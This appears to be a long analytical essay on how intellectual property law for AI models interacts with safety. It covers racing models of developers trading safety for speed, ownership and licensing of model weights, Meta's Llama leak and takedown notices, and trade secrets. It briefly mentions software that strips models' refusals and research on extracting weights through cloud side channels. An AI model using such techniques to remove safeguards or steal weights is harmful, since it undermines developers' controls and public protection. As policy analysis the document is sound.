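A closed AI model has more in common with Celera's data than with a patented gene. The developer controls access by contract and doesn't have to publish anything. In one way it has tighter control than Celera did, because Celera let anyone inspect its whole dataset, while users of a closed model see only the outputs. Research that needs the weights, such as work on how a model represents concepts internally, could therefore suffer more than research on Celera's genes did. Products that need only the outputs should suffer less, since most firms can buy access at a posted price without negotiating.

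Galasso and Schankerman found that patents blocked later innovation only where large firms owned the patents and small firms were building on them. AI also has large owners and small followers. A start-up that builds on a large developer's model has few patents to trade and may compete with the developer's own products. Like the firms that approached Celera, it may reveal a good idea to a company that can copy it.

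Fragmented ownership is a problem for training data but much less so for applications, because a firm needs access to only one model to build an application. The German reprints are an imperfect guide to training data because they made copies cheaper for readers, who needed no licence to use the contents.

AI models may also be available to study for less time than genes. Scientists could return to Celera's genes in 2003 and find them unchanged, but an AI developer may replace or withdraw a model within a year or two, before outsiders have had a chance to study it properly. Some of what they would have learned may apply to its successor, but some may be lost for good.

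The number of projects built on Llama, Meta's leaked model, overstates how many projects the leak added overall, because researchers who can't use one model can often switch to another. Without the leak, some of the same people would have built on a different model, just as some geneticists probably moved from Celera's genes to free ones.

The incentive to make the first invention should count for more in AI than it can in these studies. Training is so expensive that even a modest fall in investment could cancel out a 20% or 30% gain in follow-on work.

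Economists have generally counted follow-on work as a benefit, which is reasonable for diagnostic tests and chemistry papers. But for AI models, a count of follow-on work would include versions with the safeguards removed.

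## How protection changes the safety choices of competing developers

Stronger protection could reduce racing by securing the leader's position, or increase it by raising the value of winning. Researchers have built several models of how competitors trade safety for speed. These models weren't designed to study intellectual property, but they include factors it can change, such as the size of a lead and the value of winning.

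### A race between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

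A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ, while staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore stays behind if

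(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake, so

winner's safety = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead halves to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2. If the lead and enmity instead both double, to 0.4 and 1, safety stays at 0.4.

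The model may overstate how cautious leaders would be, because it assumes they gain nothing by finishing early and so spend their whole lead on safety. A real company could use some of its lead to develop new products or increase profits.

### Four effects of stronger protection

Stronger protection can increase the leader's lead by making its weights and methods harder for rivals to copy. On its own, a larger lead makes the winner safer, up to the point where the lead is as large as enmity and the winner already takes full precautions.

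Protection can also enlarge the prize. If the winner can shut others out of the market, second place is worth less and enmity rises. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a policy that does the reverse, in which every developer promises to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If the winner gives away a share *τ*, enmity is multiplied by

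(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τw*),

where *w* is how much developers dislike the money going to good causes, on the same scale as enmity. Suppose they promise half the profit and *w* is 0.2. Enmity then falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and a lead of 0.2 gives safety of 0.72 instead of 0.4.

Third, protection affects the number of rivals. Armstrong and colleagues assume that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *μ*, so the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1). More teams usually means a closer race. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster in their model is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Protection may drive out small developers by making data, licences or lawsuits too expensive for them. It may also attract new developers by making the prize larger.

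Finally, secrecy hides developers' progress from each other, as well as their methods. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that knowledge generally makes a race more dangerous, but the results from their formulas are more mixed. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, first when a team can easily win by cutting corners and then when capability counts for more.

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 |
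|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 78% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both cases. In 2013 the authors thought AI teams were close to that state, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's developers can test their own models, so secrecy mostly moves them from the bottom row of the table to the middle one, which raises the danger in the first case and lowers it in the second.

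Secrecy can also make extra rivals lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With enmity at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

These effects can cancel each other out. Suppose protection lengthens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3. If it also raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If it raises enmity to 0.9 instead, safety falls to 0.33. Protection makes the winner safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

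The effect on developers' safety choices probably depends on the type of protection. Guarding weights against theft mainly preserves a developer's lead, while a broad patent that keeps competitors out of a market mainly increases the reward for winning. A safety argument for guarding weights therefore doesn't necessarily support broad patents.

### How leakage limits a lead

A lead depends partly on how quickly knowledge leaks from the leader to its followers, through published papers, departing staff or theft. Suppose the leader makes one unit of progress a month. A follower makes 0.7 units through its own research and also closes a share *d* of the gap each month through leakage. The gap stops changing when the two are moving equally fast:

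1 = 0.7 + *d* × gap, so gap = (1 − 0.7)/*d*.

If *d* is 0.05, the gap settles at 6 units, or six months of the leader's progress. Halving *d* doubles the gap to 12 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives the same expression for a leading country and a follower.

To apply the race formula, suppose that full precautions would delay a developer by 30 months. A six-month lead then equals 0.2 on the model's scale, and with enmity at 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4. A 12-month lead would double the winner's safety to 0.8.

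But the longer lead takes years to build up. A year after leakage halves, the gap has grown only from 6 months to about 7.6. The time for which the leader could stop work and still be ahead also grows slowly. It is

ln(1 + *d* × gap/0.7)/*d*,

which is 7.1 months at first, 7.8 months just after leakage halves, and 14.3 months once the gap has finished growing. Stronger trade secret protection would therefore do little for a leader that needs to pause soon.

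The leader also learns from other developers. If secrecy throughout the industry slowed the leader's progress from 1 unit a month to 0.85, without slowing the follower's own research, the gap would settle at 6 units again. The leader's slower progress would cancel out the benefit of less leakage.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month through leakage. Leakage at first provides 81% of the follower's progress, but it slows as the gap narrows, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Halving leakage extends this to 14.9 months. The chance of a global catastrophe then falls from 29% to 25% if the leader still pauses for 12 months, and to 18% if it pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the leader using the extra time for safety. Gan calculated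 the leakage rate from an assumed lead and catch-up time, so it isn't evidence of how much leaks in practice.

### Bostrom's case for and against openness

Bostrom argued that openness about algorithms and code would make competition closer in the last stage of AI development. If all developers have the same methods, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front.

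A leader in a close race can't easily delay. Suppose it needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of its system works. If a rival is one month behind, doing that work means giving up the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. The leader also can't accept a handicap such as a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more developers near the front, the more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

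Bostrom also gave reasons to favour openness. Outside researchers could look for dangers that a developer had missed, and they might care more about the public good than the developer does. He thought developers could fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on safety. Openness about capabilities would also give society more time to prepare. Shared technology would make it harder for a small group to keep all the benefits of AI.

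His argument about sharing the benefits fits the race formula well. If developers expect to benefit whoever wins, they have less reason to put speed first. Openness would then reduce both enmity and the lead, so the winner could end up either safer or less safe.

A promise to share the benefits works only if developers can't take it back. Bostrom also suggests that a project might share its early research and become secretive near the critical stage. Early research would probably have spread anyway, so sharing it reduces safety only slightly. But rivals who expect the project to close later have no reason to trust that it will share the benefits.

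Bostrom treated different kinds of openness separately. He strongly favoured sharing safety techniques, as long as this didn't reveal too much else, and was more worried about sharing code and scientific results in the final stage.

### How the size of the prize affects racing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each company keeps some value and one wins an extra prize. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival to the prize by 2.5.

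Companies in this model race partly to win the prize and partly because each one counts only part of the danger its own speed adds. The first row below is the main scenario, and each of the other rows changes one thing.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies, prize is half the industry's final value | 50% | 75% |
| Prize is a quarter of the value | 8% | 49% |
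| Prize is three-quarters of the value | 95% | 81% |
| Two companies | 11% | 53% |
| Four companies | 95% | 81% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule sets the same research share for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

If protection gives the winner a larger share of the industry's value, companies race harder. If it leaves fewer companies, they race less.

These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75% starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, so strong competition is partly an assumption. The contest for the prize explains 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. If the starting risk is 25%, it explains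 44%.

Companies respond to better safety research by going faster, which cancels part of the benefit. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would have cut the risk from 75% to 63% if companies had kept to their old speed. But they raised the share of computing power used for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk fell only to 66%.

Gan's result on openness looks like the opposite of Bostrom's. If every company published each capability finding immediately, they would all advance together and none could get ahead by working faster, so in the model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan warns that real publication comes with delays, that companies would keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would read the results.

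The two arguments are about different amounts of openness. Bostrom worried about developers that share enough to bring rivals close but can still win through a final step they keep private or more computing power. Gan's result depends on no developer being able to get ahead. Partial openness could therefore be more dangerous than either strict secrecy or complete sharing. Openness is nearly always partial in practice, so Bostrom's warning seems more relevant to a single company deciding whether to publish.

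### Hidden progress and mutual restraint

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. Real developers can watch each other and respond, which gives them a chance to slow down together. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention.

In their model, each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a rate *β* as its rival improves.

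The outcome depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*.

The first is what a firm gains from exceeding the safe speed if its rival does too, and the second is what it gains by speeding up while its rival's speed stays the same. In one of their examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, firms that start level can't keep to the safe pace indefinitely. Between the cutoffs, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, always racing is no longer a firm's best response, but restraint still can be.

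Stronger protection could raise *α* by letting a firm earn more from each improvement. If *α* rose from 2 to 3, the cutoffs would rise to 1 and 1.5, and firms facing a risk of 0.9 could no longer sustain restraint. But protection could also raise *β*, because a rival with stronger rights takes more of a firm's business. If *β* rose from 1 to 1.5 with *α* still at 2, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The firms would then gain less from racing together, so they could agree to slow down at lower levels of risk.

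*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In that model, a developer faces the same shared risk whether it moves first or second, so the risk doesn't affect its choice, and the fear of coming second drives both developers to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger restrains firms because the leader can reduce it by slowing down. A developer that believes someone else will take the same risk anyway doesn't have that reason to wait.

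Fudenberg and Koh also looked at firms that hide their progress until they release a model. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead before the other can respond. With *g* at 0.5 and a six-month delay, that lead equals three months of full-speed progress. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of 0.9, the maximum delay under their formula is 0.61 units of time. At a risk of 0.6, it is 0.09. Shorter delays don't guarantee restraint, because both firms could still race.

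Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that can't restart once they stop. A firm that stops first loses from any delay before its rival stops, so it has another reason to want to see what the rival is doing.

Knowing a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues found in some cases, but it can also help competitors enforce an agreement to slow down. This second effect could be important in AI because developers release models repeatedly and react to each other. To enforce such an agreement, they need to reveal how capable their unreleased models are, but not how they made them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using an outside evaluator of AI models, such as METR. A trade secret law that protected methods but allowed evaluators to report capabilities could preserve the leading developer's advantage while letting competitors see who was speeding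 up.

### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which 338 people recruited online were paired as competing technology companies in a simple race. In each round, each player chose either a safe option that moved them one step forward or an unsafe option that moved them 1.5 steps. The unsafe option also earned 1.4 more points, whatever the other player did.

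A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had made unsafe choices risked losing everything. This risk rose the more often a player chose the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The experiment supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

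When the race was level and a player's own last choice had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Being ahead seemed to make players more careful. After both players had chosen safely, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant and lost significance when first-round choices were excluded. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated effect of a lead was to raise the odds of another unsafe choice.

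The evidence that players copied an opponent's unsafe choices is therefore stronger than the evidence for the effect in the paper's title. Both findings need retesting because they come from analyses that the researchers planned after seeing the first results. The prize and the number of rivals were the same in every group, so the experiment can't show how players would respond to stronger protection.

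### Quantities nobody has measured

None of these models measures how much a change in the law would lengthen a lead or raise the value of winning. We would need both numbers even to predict whether safety would improve. If a new rule lengthened the lead by 10% and raised enmity by 15%, the winner's safety in the example would fall from 0.4 to 0.38. If the percentages were reversed, it would rise to 0.42.

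The models also don't measure how much speed a developer gives up for a given precaution. Some precautions may barely slow a developer or may even help its business, since customers value a model that reliably follows instructions. Others, such as delaying a release for months, could set it back badly, and a longer lead matters much more for these.

All these models assume that disaster comes from the developers in the race. Stolen weights matter only because they help a competitor catch up, so the models don't measure the harm from someone who copies an AI model and removes its safeguards without trying to build a better one. They also leave out the possibility that secrecy will stop a developer from warning its rivals about a danger it has found.

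## Who owns model weights, and whether their licences bind

A person who strips the safeguards from a copied model may never have dealt with its developer. To stop that person in court, the developer needs a right it can enforce against people with whom it has no contract, and it is doubtful that any existing right in model weights meets this need. Licences tend not to address the problem. Meta's licence for its Llama models, as quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights" without specifying which rights.

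### Copyright needs a human author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register US copyright in a picture, listing his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as the author. A federal appeals court ruled against him because the statute requires a human author, according to Penn Libraries. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, the law firm Finnegan reports.

Thaler had named no human author, which made the case easy. The appeals court said people can still own works they make with AI's help, and a developer could argue that a trained model is such a work. Its engineers choose the data, design the architecture and set the training procedure, and the computer carries out their plan. US courts have protected photographs since 1884 on similar grounds, because the photographer arranges the scene even though the camera records it. *Training Foundation Models as Data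 Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether such choices make the trainers authors of the weights.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. They compare training a model with prompting an image generator. The US Copyright Office likens a prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist", because the machine determines how to carry it out. They argue that an engineer's influence over the weights is at least as indirect, since an automated process sets billions of numbers that no person chose. Training also differs from photography, where the photographer's choices show in the picture. Two training runs with different random starting numbers end with different weights, even if the engineers made all the same choices.

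Henderson and Lemley also object that weights are functional. Copyright doesn't cover methods, and weights are in effect a method for turning inputs into outputs. But ordinary software is functional too, and courts have protected even its object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. This reply again depends on the authorship argument, so a court that accepted the engineers' choices as authorship might protect the weights as a kind of software.

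A developer could instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. It would then have to argue that the model stores that data, which developers tend to deny when authors sue them. The developer does own the copyright in any code its programmers wrote to run the model, but someone who has the weights can usually write replacement code.

British law may be more favourable to developers. The UK's 1988 copyright act treats the person who made the arrangements for creating a computer-generated work as its author, but a court would still have to accept that model weights, which are a file of numbers, count as an original literary work.

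### Patents and the European database right

A patent can cover a new training method or architecture, but not the resulting weights. US courts have held that data on its own falls outside every category of invention that patent law protects. A patent on the architecture would still help against people who have no contract with the developer, because anyone who runs the weights must also run the architecture. But the transformer design that most language models share is already public, so the patent could cover only the developer's own changes, and the developer would have to disclose those changes to rivals.

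A patent on the training method is even less useful, because someone who downloads finished weights never trains anything. US law forbids selling a product made with a patented process, but an appeals court ruled in 2003 that this applies to physical goods and not to information.

The European Union has a separate right for databases, which lasts 15 years and doesn't require a human author. It goes to a maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. The law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually. Model weights don't seem to fit that definition, even though training them is expensive, because a single weight is meaningless without the others.

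The cost of training may not count as the kind of investment that the EU database right protects. In a 2004 case about British horse racing lists, the European Court of Justice ruled that only money spent on finding and checking existing material counts, not money spent on creating new material. If a developer spends $50 million on gathering and cleaning data and $450 million on training, the $450 million probably doesn't count, because it goes towards creating the weights. The $50 million could support a right, but in the dataset rather than the weights. Only makers based in the EU can hold the right, which excludes most frontier developers.

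### A Chinese ruling on copied parameters

On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found another way to protect weights. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, had trained a model on artists' drawings and matching real-life images to turn users into animated characters. Yiruike later added a similar effect to its app, B612. The court found the two models' structure and internal data nearly identical, and Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences.

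According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, the court protected Douyin's model under unfair-competition law but not copyright. It reasoned that Douyin had invested heavily in the model and earned income and a market advantage from it. The court therefore held that the model's structure and parameters were "competitive interests" (judgment quoted in China Law & Practice's *In the News*, 2025) and that Yiruike had breached business ethics by using them without permission. In April 2026 the court presented the case as one of ten notable decisions, China Daily reported.

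Douyin didn't need a contract with Yiruike to win, so this kind of claim can succeed against someone who has no contract with the model's developer. Rivals can still train similar models through their own work. But the law concerns competition between businesses, so it may not apply to a hobbyist or criminal who alters a model and sells nothing. A similar claim could fail in the United States, where federal copyright law overrides many state-law claims that amount to a ban on copying. Henderson and Lemley point out that federal law can override these claims even when the copied material has no copyright protection.

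### A ban on military use

Suppose a developer publishes a model under a licence that forbids military use and requires anyone who shares the model to pass on the terms. A user accepts the licence, then reposts the weights elsewhere without the terms. A stranger who works for a weapons maker downloads that copy.

The first user has broken a contract, so the developer can sue, though it may struggle to show what it lost on a model it gives away. The stranger hasn't agreed to anything, so they need permission to copy the weights only if copyright covers them. In that case, the only permission available excludes military use.

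| Who uses the model for military work | If copyright covers the weights | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The first user, who accepted the licence | Breach of contract and infringement | Breach of contract |
| A stranger who accepted the same terms on another site | Breach of contract and infringement | Possibly breach of contract |
| A stranger who never saw the terms | Infringement | Probably nothing |

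Open-source software licences rely on copyright. A programmer who ignores the conditions loses the right to copy the code, wherever they got it. Developers of AI models have adopted these licences without being sure that they own any copyright in the weights.

Even a valid copyright in model weights might not let the owner stop an army from using them. When the US government or its contractor uses a protected work for the government, federal law lets the owner claim compensation but not an injunction. In practice, the owner can't enforce the copyright against a foreign army either. The licence's ban on military use is therefore weakest against armies, its main target.

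The contract with the first user could also fail, because state law governs contracts and federal copyright law may override it. US appeals courts disagree about when this happens. One refused to let the lyrics site Genius enforce its terms against Google, which had allegedly copied lyrics that Genius didn't own. Another enforced a ban on commercial use of a database of telephone listings, even though it assumed copyright didn't protect the listings. Henderson and Lemley think a restriction on harmful uses has a better chance of being enforced than a ban on building competing products, because it governs what people do with the model and not just copying.

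Most published models have no such restriction. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had permissive open-source licences. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable-use policy. Some developers undercut their own rules. Alibaba has announced a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the models' documentation doesn't mention it, and most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which already gives everyone broad permission. Chae and colleagues add that developers of open-weight models often can't see what people do with them after downloading.

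Someone who removes the safeguards from downloaded weights probably doesn't break US hacking law either. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited the main federal statute to people who enter parts of a computer system that are closed to them, and the downloader already has the whole model. The Copyright Office has also said that getting round a model's guardrails doesn't count as breaking a copy-protection lock.

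Lawmakers have nevertheless begun to rely on these licences. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a developer that learns a licensee has disabled the hidden labels on AI-generated content must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The act also orders the licensee to stop using the system, so the licensee's duty to stop doesn't depend on copyright. But someone who never took a licence may not count as a licensee under the act.

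### Meta's attempt to recall Llama

The leak of Meta's first Llama model tested whether a developer can recall leaked weights. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) dates the leak to 3 March 2023. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) told the code-sharing site GitHub that it owned the copyright or other exclusive rights in material that people were downloading through the site. GitHub processed the notice against one repository and all its copies, 403 in total. *Legal issue(s)*, a post on Hugging Face by osanseviero, says Meta also asked that site to take down a page, alleging copyright infringement or "improper/unauthorized use".

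Meta didn't have to prove that it owned a copyright. US law shields a website from liability for its users' infringement if it promptly removes material after receiving a notice. The user can object, and the site may then restore the material unless the claimant sues. Few people will risk a lawsuit against a company as large as Meta, so a notice can keep material offline even when the copyright claim is doubtful.

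But people were also sharing the weights through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers, so there was no single website to notify. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the leak, noted that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright. A Stanford team that had adapted Llama to follow instructions held back the adapted weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. The takedown effort may have slowed legitimate research more than misuse. On 18 July Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download.

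A leak of a larger model might be easier to contain. Llama could run on ordinary devices, but a leading model today needs expensive chips, which many people with a leaked copy would have to rent from companies that respond to legal notices. Such notices wouldn't stop a government or a large criminal group with its own hardware.

Legal notices can still be effective against people who can be found. In May 2026 Heretic, a project whose software removes models' refusals, deleted its modified Llama models after receiving a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. Because the project complied, the licence wasn't tested in court. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley had found no case in which a developer sought damages or an injunction to enforce such terms.

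### Whether to create a new right in weights

Lawmakers could close the gap by creating a right against copying weights. Restrictions on use could then bind people who obtained the file without agreeing to a licence, and courts would have a clear basis for ordering websites to remove copies. Some developers might publish models they would otherwise keep secret. The right needn't stop anyone from training a similar model independently, so it could protect a developer's lead while increasing the reward for finishing first by less than a broad patent would. The United States passed a similar law for computer chips in 1984, which protected chip layouts for ten years and allowed reverse engineering. Lawmakers could also make the right conditional on safety measures.

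The economic case is weak, however, because leading developers already invest heavily without such a right. Europe's database right is a discouraging precedent, because the European Commission's 2005 evaluation found no proof that it had increased database production.

Henderson and Lemley object mainly to letting companies decide which uses are lawful. Many licences forbid competition as well as harmful uses, and their terms can deter good-faith research. If a new right backed these terms, a researcher who broke them could face an infringement claim as well as a contract dispute. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) instead propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones.

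Henderson and Lemley would prefer statutes that prohibit harmful uses directly. Such a law applies to everyone, whichever model they use and however they obtained it. Public authorities can enforce it even when the developer has no interest in acting. San Francisco's city attorney, for example, has sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

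This seems the better approach for published models. The case for a narrow rule on stolen weights is stronger, because trade secret protection can disappear once a thief publishes them. A ban on knowingly using stolen weights would cover that situation without giving developers control over everyone who builds on a model they chose to release.

### Closed models and published ones

Secrecy protects the weights of closed models almost entirely. Trade secret law applies even to third parties who know, or should know, that the weights were stolen, so the developer has little need for copyright while the weights stay secret. McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that leaving weights outside copyright has only changed the source of exclusive control over what AI systems learn.

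To enforce its terms on a published model, a developer depends on contracts with the people who accepted them and on websites that honour its notices. These methods work best against established companies. Meta can end Llama's licence for any breach and demand that the user delete the model. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, says this could seriously disrupt a business that has built a product on Llama. An anonymous user with a private copy has much less to lose. A licence is therefore unlikely to prevent a use that the developer considers too dangerous to allow, so the developer has to take that risk into account when deciding whether to publish the weights.

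## Trade secrets, staff moves and leaks between laboratories

Trade secret law protects a closed model's weights much better than the know-how that produced them, because copying a file usually leaves evidence, while explaining a method to a new employer may not.

### What a laboratory has to prove

US companies usually sue over trade secrets under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A laboratory might sue, for example, if it discovered that presenting its training data in a certain order cut the cost of a training run by a fifth, and it believed a rival had taken the method.

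The laboratory must first say exactly what the secret is, since "our training process" is too vague. It must then show that the method isn't generally known and that rivals couldn't easily work it out by lawful means. The claim fails if someone has already published the method. The method must also be valuable because others don't have it, which is easy to show when it saves $100 million on a $500 million training run.

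The laboratory must also show that it took reasonable measures to keep the method secret. Courts look at confidentiality agreements, limits on who can open the files, labels on documents and what the company does when someone leaves. A laboratory that let all its staff copy the method onto personal laptops might lose its case even if it proved the theft. The requirement therefore rewards good security, and the same controls make a dangerous model harder to steal.

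The reasonable security that trade secret law requires can fall well short of what would stop a foreign intelligence service. In 1970 a US appeals court let DuPont sue two photographers who had flown over its half-built chemical plant, where a secret process was visible from above. The court didn't expect DuPont to roof the site during construction. A laboratory that takes ordinary precautions can likewise keep its legal claim while leaving its weights exposed to a skilled attacker. The harm that a stolen model could do to the public is also not part of the test.

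Finally, the laboratory must show that the rival acquired, disclosed or used the secret wrongfully, for example by persuading an engineer to break a duty of confidence. Independent discovery is a complete defence, so the rival could win by producing research notes dated before the engineer arrived. Reverse engineering is also a defence, but it would rarely reveal the order of a model's training data. Whether this defence covers collecting a model's outputs in bulk is disputed.

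If the laboratory wins, a judge can order the rival to stop using the method, though the rival's engineers will still remember what they learned. The judge can also order the rival to pay the laboratory for its losses and for what the rival gained, and can add up to twice that sum for wilful theft.

### How know-how gets out

Departing staff probably carry most of the secrets that move between laboratories. An engineer who has spent a year on large training runs knows which ideas failed, and can save a new employer months simply by not suggesting them. Knowledge of failed experiments can count as a trade secret, but it is hard to separate from the general skill that any employee may take to a new job.

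Publication is the most complete leak, and the only one that the laboratory chooses.

Suppliers can also learn about a laboratory's plans, because the kind of data it orders can reveal what it is trying to teach its next model. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI, which supplied human-labelled training data to several of Meta's competitors. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave.

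Cloud companies hold something more valuable, the model weights, because many developers run their models on rented chips. *CloakLM* describes how an attacker could read the weights by using a neighbouring customer's machine, another chip on the same internal network, or a device plugged into the server. Earlier research showed that someone monitoring the traffic between a computer and its AI chip could reconstruct a neural network exactly. Hardware that encrypts this traffic exists, but it slows responses by roughly 10% to 20%, and most developers do without it. A court would probably not consider the lack of encryption unreasonable while it remains normal in the industry.

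The remaining route is deliberate theft, by hackers or by employees with access.

### Why California matters

A non-compete agreement is an employee's promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce nearly all of them since 1872. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there, so an engineer can leave one and immediately start at another.

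Other places give employers more control. Massachusetts allows non-competes of up to a year, and since 2025 Florida has allowed up to four years for some highly paid staff. English courts enforce non-competes if the terms are reasonable, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some of its UK staff for as long as 12 months. Much of what an AI engineer knows about a former employer's methods may be out of date after a year.

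Some states also let an employer block a move without a non-compete, if the new job is so similar that the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets. In 1995, PepsiCo used this argument to block a manager for several months from taking a job at Quaker, which made a competing sports drink. California courts reject this "inevitable disclosure" doctrine because they think it would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes, as *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains. The federal act also bars courts from restricting someone's employment merely because of what they know.

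Free movement of staff has mixed effects on safety. It spreads capability research between laboratories and shortens the leader's lead, but it also spreads knowledge of how to make models safer and lets people leave a company they consider careless. A group of OpenAI staff left partly because of disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. A year-long non-compete might have delayed them or kept them at OpenAI. Their departure also added another competitor at the frontier, and in the racing models, more competitors generally mean more danger.

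### xAI's case against OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives allegedly left xAI for OpenAI in quick succession. xAI accused one of them, Xuechen Li, of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying code to his own device. Both had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter.

xAI sued OpenAI, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 with permission to try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

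xAI's new complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It said OpenAI had asked him to discuss a past project, and that specialists in his own field had listened. The first of his slides bore the words "confidential material". In June Lin dismissed the case again, this time for good, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*.

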